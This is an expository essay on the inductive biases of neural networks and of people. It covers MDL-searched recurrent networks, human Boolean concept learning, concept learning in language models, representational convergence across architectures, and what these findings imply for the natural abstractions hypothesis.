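Standard training fixes the size of a recurrent network in advance and adjusts only its weights. Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, instead searched for the network that minimises

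bits to describe the network + bits to describe the data using the network.

The description lists every unit, connection and weight. It writes weights as fractions, so 2/5 takes fewer bits than a fraction with larger numbers. More complicated types of unit also take more bits, such as 8 for a hard step compared with 4 for a ReLU. Gradient descent can't add or remove units, so the researchers used a genetic algorithm. It kept a population of 125,000 networks, made random changes to them, and favoured those with shorter total descriptions.

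One task was to predict the next symbol in strings of a's followed by equally many b's. From 500 examples with at most 22 a's, the search found a network with one hidden unit, whose value goes up by 1 for each a and down by 1 for each b. When the value returns to zero, the network predicts the end of the string. The network is small enough that Lan and colleagues could prove it gives the correct probabilities for strings of any length, to within one part in a million. Ordinary recurrent networks trained by gradient descent reached 99.8% accuracy on the symbols that can be predicted with certainty, but none reached 100%.

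For strings of a's, then b's, then as many c's as a's and b's combined, the search found a network with one counter, which goes up for any symbol that is not a c. A programmer might instead count the a's and b's separately.

The method failed to find a perfect network for matching two types of brackets, which requires a stack. Lan and colleagues built a suitable network by hand. Its total description was 147,804 bits, compared with 148,497 for the best network the search had found. The correct network therefore scored better on the objective, as it did in Shaw and colleagues' parity experiment with transformers, but the search did not find it. Lan and colleagues suggest that a partly built stack may be useless, so small changes that each shorten the description might never produce a complete one.

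## Which concepts humans and networks find hard

Psychologists have measured which Boolean functions people find hard to learn. Their experiments replace the string of bits with an object that has a few two-valued features. A category is a function that separates the objects that belong from those that don't. Networks can learn the same categories, so researchers can compare how hard each one is for people and for networks.

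### The six types of Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins

In 1961, Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins studied categories that each contained four objects from a set of eight. The objects had three features, which could be shape (square or triangle), size (large or small) and line (solid or dotted). There are 70 ways to choose four objects from eight, but only six types of category if we count two categories as the same type when swapping features, or swapping the two values of a feature, turns one into the other.

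| Type | Example of a category | Formula length (Feldman) | Sensitivity | Can one threshold unit compute it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Squares | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| II | Large squares and small triangles | 4 | 2 | No |
| III | Solid squares and large dotted figures | 6 | 1.5 | No |
| IV | Figures with at least two of: square, large, solid | 6 | 1.5 | Yes |
| V | All squares except the small dotted one, plus the small dotted triangle | 6 | 2 | No |
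| VI | Figures with exactly one or all three of: square, large, solid | 10 | 3 | No |

Type I copies one bit, and type II is XOR on two bits or its negation. Type IV is majority and type VI is parity. Every category contains half of the objects, so all six types have the same entropy, and a bias towards low entropy cannot favour one over another.

Participants saw one object at a time, guessed its category and learned whether they were right. They made the fewest errors on type I, followed by type II. Types III, IV and V were about equally hard, and type VI was the hardest. Memorising eight labels would take the same effort for every type, so the differences suggest that people look for rules.

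### How much formula length explains

Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, proposed that a category's difficulty depends on its Boolean complexity, the number of literals in its shortest formula using AND, OR and NOT. Unlike in a DNF, these operators can be nested freely. His values for the six types, shown in the table, exactly match the order of difficulty for humans.

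He then tested 41 types of category with three or four features. Each type divided the objects into examples and non-examples, with two to four objects in the smaller group. The objects were drawings of amoebas whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number. Participants saw all the objects at once, sorted into the two groups, for five seconds per object in the smaller group. Then they had to classify each object from memory.

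Accuracy fell as Boolean complexity rose. People also did better when the smaller group contained the examples. Together, these factors explained about half of the variance in accuracy. Among categories with the same numbers of features and examples, complexity alone explained between 37% and 98% of the variance, although some of these comparisons included only three types.

The effect of group size may also explain the older finding that people learn AND more easily than OR. Both formulas have two literals, but AND is true for only one of the four combinations of two features, while OR is true for three.

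The exact match for the six types depends on a mistake. Vigo later identified a technical problem in Feldman's paper, as Carcassi and Szymanik (2022) mention in *Neural Networks Track the Logical Complexity of Boolean Concepts*. Feldman used approximate methods to shorten his formulas, and at least two of the formulas can be shortened further. Type III is (solid AND square) OR (dotted AND large), which has four literals, the same as type II. Type IV is (square AND (large OR solid)) OR (large AND solid), which has five. With these lengths, Boolean complexity still puts type I first and type VI last, but it no longer explains why people find type II easier than type III.

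### Which logical operations people seem to use

Formula length also depends on which operations the language contains. If XOR were a basic operation, types V and VI would need only three literals each, while type IV would need at least four. If difficulty followed formula length in such a language, people would learn parity (type VI) more easily than majority (type IV), but they don't. The human order of difficulty for the six types is therefore some evidence against a human description language in which XOR adds no more length than AND.

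*A Rational Analysis of Rule-Based Concept Learning* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2008) predicts human learning with a Bayesian model called Rational Rules. Its prior comes from a grammar that builds DNF formulas at random, piece by piece, so longer formulas are less probable. The model also assumes that each label is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^b), which is about 5% when b = 3.

*Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths, 2024) reports the model's error rates in that setting as 0%, 17%, 24%, 24%, 25% and 48% on types I to VI. This matches the human order of difficulty, even though types II and III both have DNFs with four literals. Type II is probably easier because the model first draws the probabilities of the grammar's rules at random, which makes a feature that has already appeared in a formula more likely to appear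 again. Type II uses two features twice each, while type III uses all three.

Rational Rules assumes that people think in DNFs. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, point out that researchers usually assume the basic operations instead of measuring them. They combined different sets of operations with the same method of approximate Bayesian learning. Each set predicts different learning curves, so human learning curves are evidence about which set people use. A fairly rich set of Boolean operations fitted people's answers better than a minimal one. This inference depends on people learning roughly as the Bayesian model does.

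Carcassi and Szymanik made a similar comparison for networks. For each of the 65,536 functions of four features, they trained 25 small ReLU networks with two hidden layers and measured difficulty by the average loss during training. They also calculated the length of each function's shortest formula in 358 languages with different sets of operations.

Functions with longer formulas tended to be harder to learn in every language, but the rank correlation ranged from 0.22 to 0.77 and was much lower for languages that included XOR or its negation. These networks and people therefore both find parity hard. But the study did not include human data, and an average over 65,536 functions can hide disagreements about particular functions.

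### Why plain networks find type IV easier than type II

People usually find type II (XOR on two features) easier than type IV (majority on three), but a plain network trained by gradient descent learns type IV more easily.

Any single feature predicts the category of six of the eight objects in type IV but only four in type II, which is no better than chance. When majority (type IV) is written as a weighted sum of parities, as in the discussion of sensitivity, three of its four equally large terms are single features. XOR (type II) has only one term, the parity of its two features. A learner that only adds up weighted features can therefore remove three quarters of the squared error on type IV but none of it on type II. Gradient training tends to fit single-feature correlations first, so it makes quick progress on type IV but little on type II until the hidden units combine the two relevant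 features.

Judging objects by their similarity to known examples gives the same order. Each object has three neighbours that differ from it in one feature. In type II, one of these neighbours is in the same category as the object, compared with an average of 1.5 in type IV. *REFRESH* (2021), which presents a model of similarity and categorisation, notes that type II would be harder than types III, IV and V if people relied on similarity alone.

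*Human Category Learning* (1993) compared networks with new human data. Unlike people, a standard network trained by backpropagation, the usual method for calculating gradients, did not learn to focus on the relevant features. It could also be too sensitive to whether a single linear boundary separates the categories.

### ALCOVE and learned attention to features

Kruschke (1991), in *ALCOVE*, designed a network that can concentrate on some features and ignore others. It has an adjustable attention strength α_i for each feature i. Unlike attention in a transformer, this is a single learned number that does not change from one input to the next. Each hidden unit stores one training object. If h_i is that object's value for feature i and x_i is the new object's, the unit's activity is

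e^(−c Σ α_i |h_i − x_i|),

where c is a fixed constant. The more the two objects differ in features with high attention, the lower the activity. The output for each category is a weighted sum of these activities, and gradient descent adjusts both the weights and the attention strengths.

A simplified calculation shows how attention can reverse the order of types II and IV. Suppose features are 0 or 1 and c = 1. For each object, a learner adds up its similarity to all eight objects, including itself, then calculates what share of the total comes from the object's own category.

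| Attention to the three features | Type II | Type IV (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 79% | 84% |
| 3, 3, 0 | 91% | 73% |

The third feature is irrelevant in type II, so moving attention away from it makes the categories easier to tell apart. Type IV depends equally on all three features, so moving attention away from one of them makes the categories harder to tell apart.

With four constants fitted to human data, ALCOVE can match the human order of difficulty. Both ALCOVE and a standard network learn by gradient descent and need no earlier training, so the architecture explains the difference between them. Kruschke also reports that a standard network with adjustable attention on its inputs and fixed weights from the inputs to the hidden units behaves much like one version of ALCOVE.

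ALCOVE's description language depends on the features that the researcher supplies. The network can stretch or shrink distances along those features but not diagonally across two of them, so it takes longer to learn categories with a diagonal boundary, as people also tend to. Kruschke based ALCOVE's design on an existing psychological theory, so the network's agreement with people supports that theory but is not evidence that networks in general come to share human preferences.

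### Experiments in which the human advantage weakens

People do not always find type II much easier than type IV. *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research* (2013) repeated the experiment online with 38 people for each of the six types. The error rate for type II was close to the rates for types III, IV and V. Many participants never mastered the harder categories, and higher pay made no significant difference.

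The researchers then added questions to check that participants understood the instructions, because some had thought the rule changed during the experiment. Performance moved closer to laboratory results. The learning curves for types II and IV were still similar, but 73% of participants mastered type II, compared with 56% for type IV.

Two laboratory studies had already found little or no advantage for type II. *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research* cites Kurtz and colleagues, who argue that the advantage depends on how strongly the instructions emphasise verbal rules. Differences between participants may also matter, because older people in the online study did slightly worse on type II.

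The advantage can also disappear when the features arrive one after another. *Learning Type I and Type II regularities* (2025) gave participants a series of three categorisation decisions in which a type II rule linked the outcomes. These participants learned no better than a group whose decisions followed no such rule.

Whether a network matches people therefore depends partly on which human experiment is used for the comparison. A network that learns types II and IV about equally easily would differ from the classic results but match some of the later ones.

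### The same network with different starting weights

Marinescu and colleagues changed a network's training history instead of its architecture. They generated 10,000 categories from the Rational Rules grammar and used them for meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small tasks. This practice adjusts the starting weights until a few steps of gradient descent are enough to learn a new category. The network had five fully connected layers and no built-in attention to features.

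In one human experiment, participants learned the categories of nine objects with four features, then classified all 16 possible objects. The network with starting weights from prior training explained 95% of the variance in their answers, while the same architecture with random starting weights explained none.

The architecture and the learning rule were the same, so training history caused this difference. However, the network with random weights gave every object a 0.52 probability of belonging to the first category. It had learned almost nothing from the nine examples, so the comparison does not show which categories it would favor after longer training.

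The six types also had the same order of difficulty for the practised network as for people at most settings. Another experiment compared a category that a single threshold unit can compute with one that no single unit can. The second was easier for both people and the network.

The network did worse on a rule that puts an object in the first category when its third and fourth features are equal. After training, people put the new object 0000 in that category 66% of the time, while Rational Rules predicted 56% and the network predicted 14%. Across all objects, the network explained 56% of the variance in people's answers and Rational Rules explained 95%. Marinescu and colleagues suggest that the grammar rarely produces this rule, so the network had little practice with similar ones. The rule is also the type II rule with an extra irrelevant feature, so plain networks' difficulty with XOR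 may have contributed.

Practice problems can also come from a language model instead of a hand-written grammar. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) used Anthropic's Claude 2 to generate them. This gives the network a prior based on the categories that the language model produces after learning from text.

In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026), networks learned first from a Bayesian model and then from people's answers. A network trained on one repetition of the experiment with the six types also predicted answers in another repetition run six years later. This shows that the network had learned more than the quirks of one group of participants. But this is weak evidence about the network's original bias, because the training data included the human preferences it reproduced.

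### Concept learning in language models

Language models can learn a category from examples in a prompt, without any change to their weights. Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld tested this with an invented word, "bnik", in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (2024). One example in a prompt might be that Alice has 3 of 10 apples, which is not bnik of the apples, and another that she has 10 of 15, which is bnik of them. After 20 such examples, the model had to judge a new case.

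The study measured a concept's complexity by the number of operations in its shortest formula. "Less than 5" needs one operation, while "between 5 and 10" needs three, because it joins two comparisons with AND. The study tested two sizes of Qwen2, from Alibaba, and two of Gemma 2, from Google. As complexity rose from one operation to five, average accuracy fell from 90% to 74% for the largest model, which has 72 billion weights, and from 83% to 66% for the Gemma model with 9 billion weights. Guessing would score 50%.

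The correlations between complexity and accuracy were strong, from −0.85 to −0.96, but each was calculated from only five averages, and the one for the largest model narrowly missed statistical significance. The drop in accuracy on more complex concepts also doesn't prove that the models prefer simple ones. A concept with more operations often contains more numbers to work out, so 20 examples may leave more uncertainty for any learner.

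A more direct test gives the model examples that fit both a simple and a complex rule. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) ran this test on OpenAI's GPT-4 with strings of bits. The simple rule copied the first bit, and the complex one took the majority of three bits. When the examples fitted both rules, GPT-4 applied the simple one to new cases. When they fitted only the majority rule, it applied that rule, so an inability to learn the majority rule does not explain why it used the simple one.

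People also find copying one feature (type I) easier than majority (type IV). But formula length and sensitivity both rank copying as simpler, so the result doesn't show which measure describes the model's preference. A choice between types II and IV would be more informative, because people usually find type II easier, but sensitivity ranks it as more complex.

None of these tests separates the effect of the transformer architecture from that of the training text, which contains many human-made categories and simple rules. Separating them would require comparing models with different architectures trained on the same text. The tested models date from 2023 and 2024, and Wang and colleagues caution that newer ones may behave differently.

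### Geometric regularity in humans, baboons and networks

The features in these experiments are easy to name, so language could help people find the rules. In 2021, Sablé-Meyer and colleagues used a visual task that also worked with baboons. Participants saw six quadrilaterals and had to find the one that differed from the rest. The 11 types of reference shape ranged from squares to quadrilaterals with no right angles, parallel sides or equal sides.

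People of different ages, cultures and levels of education all made more errors as the shapes became less regular. Baboons did much better than chance, but the regularity of the shapes did not affect their errors. CORnet, a convolutional network that imitates part of the primate visual system, produced results similar to those of the baboons. A symbolic model that described each shape by properties such as right angles and parallel sides predicted human errors better than CORnet did.

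Sablé-Meyer and colleagues concluded that human sensitivity to regularity requires symbolic representations that baboons and neural networks lack. They also retrained CORnet on the quadrilaterals and got the same result, so lack of experience with the shapes was not the whole explanation. *Relational Constraints On Neural Networks Reproduce Human Biases towards Abstract Geometric Regularity* (2023) reports this retraining and reproduces the human pattern by constraining networks to use relations between their inputs.

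Changing the training objective can also produce the human pattern. *Learning Human-Aligned Representations with Contrastive Learning and Generative Similarity* (2024) trained networks to represent two shapes similarly if the same process was likely to have generated both. Only the network with this objective showed a significant effect of regularity. Convolutional networks can therefore show the human pattern, and ordinary training to recognise objects probably explains part of the original failure.

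*Human-Like Geometric Abstraction in Large Pre-trained Neural Networks* (2024) reports that large networks produce human-like results after general training. This is further evidence against the claim that networks need built-in symbols to show the effect. The result does not identify the cause, because these networks differ from CORnet in size and training data.

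## Whether different architectures form the same internal concepts

Two networks can produce the same answers in different ways, so their outputs alone don't show whether they use the same concepts. Researchers therefore also compare representations, which are the lists of numbers that a network's layers produce for an input. Two such lists can't be meaningfully compared number by number, because they can differ in length and the order of the numbers is arbitrary.

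### Three ways to compare representations

The first method is nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input, researchers find the k inputs with the most similar representations in one network, do the same in the other network, and calculate what share of the neighbours match. The score is the average share, between 0 and 1. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that this score ignores distances. Suppose one network places a cat, a dog, a car and a lorry at 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1, 3 and 4. With k = 1 the score is 1, although the first network places the animals much farther from the vehicles.

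The second method is to look for a linear mapping from one representation to the other. In model stitching, for example, researchers join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and train only a linear layer between them. If the combined network works well, the first network's representation contains the information that the second network's later layers need. But the linear layer can discard any other information, so the two representations may still differ a great deal.

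The third method matches individual features, which are extracted from each network with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to express each representation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Many of these items, or features, respond to something people can name, such as a punctuation mark. Researchers look for features in two networks that respond to the same inputs. This method misses anything the autoencoder fails to capture. It also assumes that only a few underlying features are active at once, which *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) describes as more realistic than the assumptions behind alignment measures.

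With all three methods, a correlation can appear to be a shared concept. If every cow in the test photographs stands on grass, a network that detects cows and one that detects grass will look alike. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on correlation cannot determine what a representation is about, and recommends studying how networks use their representations in tasks.

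### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained with different objectives, data and types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They compared 78 vision models using nearest-neighbour overlap. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had more similar representations than models that did badly.

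Huh and colleagues also compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models photographs from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely it agreed with the vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16. With k = 10 and 1,024 pairs, that means an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 by chance. They leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong but noisy alignment or poor alignment.

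Their mathematical argument for convergence concerns learners that predict which events occur together. In an idealised world, the best representation f for this task satisfies

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant,

where the left side multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. If a beach and the sea each appear in 1% of scenes and appear together in 0.5%, the ratio inside the logarithm is 50. The right side depends only on the events, so a learner trained on images and one trained on text should arrive at the same similarities. This requires both kinds of data to preserve all the information about the events, which real photographs and captions do not. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) also objects that a probability distribution over events is not itself a representation, so it is unclear what the networks are supposed to converge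 to.

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why large networks would converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, and networks are biased towards simple solutions. They propose that this bias gets stronger as networks grow, which leaves fewer possible solutions.

The simplicity argument is the weakest of the three. The paper supports it with earlier work, including the experiments by Valle Pérez and colleagues on random weights, but does not test it by varying the bias. In the earlier experiments on untrained networks, extra width did not make functions simpler, and the effect of extra depth depended on the type of unit. A bias towards simplicity leads different networks to the same solution only if the same functions are simple for all of them, and majority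 and parity show that this is not always the case.

### Larger networks and larger samples

Some of the apparent convergence comes from the way researchers calculate the scores. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) studied measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs at once. Even for two unrelated representations, the expected CKA score is above zero and grows roughly as d/n, where d is the number of dimensions in each representation and n is the number of inputs. In the comparisons of vision and language models, d/n went as high as 8. The nearest-neighbour overlap expected by chance is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours compared for each input, so it doesn't depend on d.

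Deeper networks also have an advantage in similarity scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Comparing a 12-layer network with a 24-layer one gives 288 scores, and the highest of 288 chance scores is higher than a typical one.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the pairing of images and captions and recalculated the highest score each time. They took the level that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed as the new zero:

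corrected score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold).

For example, the correction turns an observed score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 into 0.17. After correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

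Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that even this agreement is coarse. Among 1,024 pairs, a photograph's ten nearest neighbours are about 1% of the collection, and they may be only loosely related to it because nothing closer is available. With more pairs to choose from, a vision model might match a car to others in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to others about the same make of car. When the researchers increased the collection to 15 million pairs, the overlap between the two models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap stayed roughly constant when they compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead.

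Pairs of models with the same type of input still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so the measure alone does not explain the fall in scores. Some of these pairs had very similar designs, such as two sizes of the language model OpenLLaMA, so their agreement provides little evidence about whether different architectures form the same concepts.

Longer captions improved the agreement between images and text, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. Vision and language models agreed fairly well on broad divisions between categories, but they arranged the details differently. Missing information in the captions therefore explains only part of the disagreement.

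Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, including recent ones. On benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the recent models did not follow the earlier trend of stronger language models aligning better with vision models. The trend partly continued on two benchmarks closer to ordinary text prediction. The test kept the vision models fixed, so alignment might still increase if both kinds of model grew.

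Models may also partly agree on structure at a larger scale than immediate neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) links all the inputs into a single network with the smallest possible total length, and compares the links across models. According to *From Plato to Aristotle*, the overlap increases with model size, but the trend weakens when the links must also have similar lengths. This again suggests that models agree more on how inputs are related than on the exact distances between them.

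### The same text in a transformer and a state-space model

The 78 vision models differed in training objective and data as well as architecture, so their scores cannot isolate the effect of architecture. Agreement between successful models also does not mean that their architectures have the same bias, because if enough data determine a single best representation, models whose architectures have very different biases may all learn it. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often aim for human-like behaviour and favour designs that suit existing hardware, so the architectures in use are a selected group.

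A better test is to train different architectures on the same data and compare the difference between them with the difference between two training runs of one architecture. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) did this in *Towards Universality* with Pythia, a transformer with 160 million weights, and Mamba, a state-space model with 130 million. Both had learned to predict the same text, split into words and word fragments in the same way.

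The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of both models, with 24,576 features per layer. They then ran a million words and word fragments from other text through the models. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature with the most highly correlated activity.

| What Pythia's features were compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Features from Mamba | 0.74 |
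| Features from another Pythia with a different random start | 0.76 |
| Features from the same Pythia, with a newly trained autoencoder | 0.81 |

By this measure, changing the architecture had barely more effect than training the transformer again. The comparison may slightly favour Mamba, because it has twice as many layers as Pythia and so twice as many features to choose from. Matching individual units instead of features showed almost no similarity between the models.

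The best matches were mostly simple features that respond to a particular word, suffix or punctuation mark. Since both models receive the same words and fragments, they could share these features without sharing more abstract concepts. Features that represented a broader theme usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. The two features in a matching pair often represented the same theme but responded most strongly to different examples. Complex features also matched less well between two Pythia models, so architecture isn't the only reason for the lower correlations.

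Wang and colleagues also compared how the models continue a repeated pattern, predicting B after A if B followed A earlier in the text. A transformer uses an induction head, which relies on another attention head to record at B's position that A came before it. In Mamba, one layer combines A and B with a short convolution and stores the result in the state. When A appears again, the model retrieves B from that state. The researchers could not explain why Mamba stores this information one position after B.

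At this level of description, the two models use the same algorithm with different components. But besides their data and objective, they also share residual connections and learning by gradient descent. Ordinary text may also contain few cases like the flip-flop task, which Mamba learned perfectly and transformers did not. The autoencoders may have missed rare features that differ between the models.

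### Clocks and pizzas

With small tasks, researchers can change one component of a network and check whether its algorithm changes. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers and take the remainder after division by 59. They varied how much each network could use attention, from normal attention to a fixed, equal weight on every position.

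Networks with normal attention tended to learn the method described earlier, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock algorithm. It places each number on a circle and adds the angles. This requires multiplying values from the two inputs, which attention can do.

With constant attention, networks tended to learn a different method, the pizza algorithm. It places the two numbers on a circle and takes their midpoint. On a 12-hour clock face, the pairs 10 and 3, 11 and 2, and 5 and 8 all add up to 1 after subtracting 12. Their midpoints all lie on the line through the centre that joins the hour hand's positions at half past 12 and half past 6. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only needs to find the line nearest to the midpoint. This requires absolute values instead of multiplication, and ReLU units can calculate them easily because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

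The pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers being added are opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both the centre, but the sums are 8 and 10. Networks reduce this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. In one network with constant attention, a single circle gave 33% accuracy and three circles gave 91%. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the outputs from single circles, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

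Both methods can solve the task perfectly, so the balance between a network's components, not the training data, determines which one it learns. Wider networks needed stronger attention before they switched to the clock algorithm, probably because width strengthens the fully connected part more than it strengthens attention. Many networks used neither method in a clear form. By the researchers' strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did.

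In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Since 59 is prime, a network cannot split the problem into exact remainders, so each unit responds to a group of numbers that are close together on one of the network's circles. Each circle narrows down the possible answers, and the correct answer gets the highest combined score. The number of circles needed grows only as the logarithm of the number we divide by.

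The researchers found this pattern in transformers with both kinds of attention and in fully connected networks, with one to four layers. They use "abstract algorithm" to mean a general plan that leaves the details open. For example, two programs can follow the same plan by searching a graph in the same order, even if they store the list of places to visit differently. Under this definition, their result is compatible with Zhong and colleagues' finding that attention changes how a network does the calculation.

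Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that finding in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They analysed groups of units together across hundreds of trained networks and concluded that networks with constant and trainable attention learn the same algorithm, with equivalent representations. If they are right, the contrast between clock and pizza comes partly from examining units and weights individually.

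Networks that use the same algorithm can look different under the standard measures, because the algorithm does not determine which circles a network uses. For example, one network might place each number t at 17t/59 of a full turn around a circle, while another places it at 3t/59. The nearest neighbours of 0 are 7 and 52 in the first network, and 20 and 39 in the second. With k = 2, the nearest-neighbour overlap is zero for every number, and no linear map can turn one circle into the other, even though both networks could add numbers in the same way.

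## What architecture-specific biases mean for the natural abstractions hypothesis

Comparisons of trained networks bear on the natural abstractions hypothesis, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed. His slides for Topos Institute's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* combine three claims:

- **The world.** Only a small part of the information in a system matters far away from it, so a short summary is enough to predict its distant effects.
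- **Human concepts.** Most human concepts, such as trees and pencils, are summaries of this kind.
- **Learners.** A wide range of cognitive architectures arrive at approximately the same concepts.

Wentworth's standard example is a gas in a box. Each collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their speeds, so an observer soon loses all useful information about where they started. Only conserved quantities remain, such as total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth argues that the observer's mental architecture makes no difference here, because these few numbers contain everything anyone could use to predict the gas.

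The example supports the claim about the world, but it supports the claim about learners only if they can find these quantities and use them as concepts. The biases of their architectures could prevent that.

### The argument from different codes

Suppose a learner's concepts are the parts of the shortest description of its experience. Each architecture has its own description language, so the shortest description may have different parts in each language. Different architectures should then divide the same data into different concepts.

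This argument assumes that concepts are whatever compresses experience best, which is doubtful. A compressed file can be very short without having a separate part for each object it describes. *Condensation and relevance* contrasts compression with condensation, a theory of concepts that Sam Eisenstat published in 2025. Condensation also shortens a description, but it sorts the information into separate parts so that answering a typical question requires only a few of them.

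According to *Elementary condensation*, Eisenstat's theory implies roughly that any two agents who divide the data well enough will agree on the concepts. If so, concepts depend less on the learner's code than the argument assumes. But the result doesn't show that two given architectures will do so, and *A summary of condensation* notes that how a learner divides the data often seems to depend on the hypotheses it considers, its prior and the details of its implementation.

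There is much better evidence that architectures have different codes. Majority is simpler than parity in some description languages and more complex in others, and transformers and LSTMs learn different functions easily. These differences matter less if they mostly concern functions that rarely occur in natural data. In the experiment with colour, size, shape and orientation, three very different architectures all relied mainly on colour.

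The same rule can also give the shortest description under different codes, because the total length includes the bits needed to correct the rule's errors. Suppose rule A is 500 bits shorter than rule B in one learner's code and 500 bits longer in another's. If A needs 0.01 fewer bits of correction per observation than B, A gives the shorter total for both learners after 50,000 observations. If A and B predict equally well, however, the learners will favor different rules no matter how much data they get.

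### How data can overwhelm a prior

The same reasoning works for learners that average over many hypotheses. Suppose two learners use the same hypotheses ν_i but give them different prior weights, w_i and v_i. Their code lengths for a hypothesis, −log2 w_i and −log2 v_i, never differ by more than 1,000 bits. Then w_i is at least 2^(−1000) v_i for every hypothesis, so for any data x,

Σ w_i ν_i(x) ≥ 2^(−1000) Σ v_i ν_i(x).

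Taking −log2 of both sides shows that the first learner's total log loss is at most 1,000 bits higher than the second's. The same holds with the learners exchanged. After a million observations, their average losses therefore differ by at most

1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.001 bits per observation.

This is the regret bound from Solomonoff induction, with a second learner in place of a single predictor. It holds for any data, even though the learners' priors for the same hypothesis can differ by a factor of about 10^301.

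Two learners can disagree sharply in some cases even when their average difference is small. One learner could be almost certain of the correct outcome on 100 occasions while the other gives it a probability of 1/1,024. The second learner's loss is then about 10 bits higher each time, or 1,000 bits in total, which is within the bound. If those 100 occasions are the unusual cases in which the learners' concepts differ, the disagreement will barely affect the average over a million observations.

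### Where the calculation fails

The bound is useful only if the gap between the code lengths is small compared with the number of observations. A learner that guesses yes-or-no answers at random loses one bit per answer, so a bound of one bit or more per answer guarantees very little. The table gives the largest average difference the bound allows, in bits per observation.

| Largest gap between code lengths | 1,000 observations | 1 million | 1 billion |
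|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 1 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 10.5 million bits | 10,500 | 10.5 | 0.01 |
| No limit | no guarantee | no guarantee | no guarantee |

A gap of 10.5 million bits is realistic for some pairs of description languages. A DNF for the parity of 20 bits is about that much longer than a circuit, if each literal takes one bit. The smallest transformer and the smallest recurrent network for the same formal language can differ in size without limit. If the learners' priors depend on these sizes, no fixed number of observations is enough for every task.

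Whether data are scarce depends on whether we count earlier experience as well as labeled examples. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples. They infer that babies must have worked out most of the possible meanings before hearing the word. A child who has watched many dogs has plenty of data about dogs, even after hearing the word "dog" only twice. For rare events, both labeled examples and earlier experience may be scarce, so the learner's bias has more influence.

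A hypothesis that a learner can't express has zero prior weight and infinite code length. A fixed-precision transformer, for example, can't express the rule for recognising strings of any length with an even number of a's. More data can't remove this limit, although the transformer may do well on all the lengths that occur in practice.

The calculation also assumes that learners consider every hypothesis, while gradient descent makes small changes to a single set of weights. A commenter on Wentworth's update roughly estimates that if a solution has 1,000 parts that are useless until all of them are in place, the search time grows like e^(1000c), where c is a constant that depends on the training method. If training can add the parts in useful groups of at most 50, the time grows only like e^(50c). The commenter has not tested this estimate or worked out the mathematics in detail, but it is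 consistent with the experiments in which gradient descent was slow to find sparse parities. An architecture can affect which parts are useful on their own, so two networks with similar priors might still learn different solutions.

### Equal predictions with different concepts

Learners that make identical predictions can use different concepts. Suppose one sensor reports the result of a fair coin toss, and a second sensor gives the same report 90% of the time. One learner might treat the first report as the basic fact and the second as a copy with errors, while another might do the reverse. A third might assume a hidden coin that each sensor misreads about 5% of the time.

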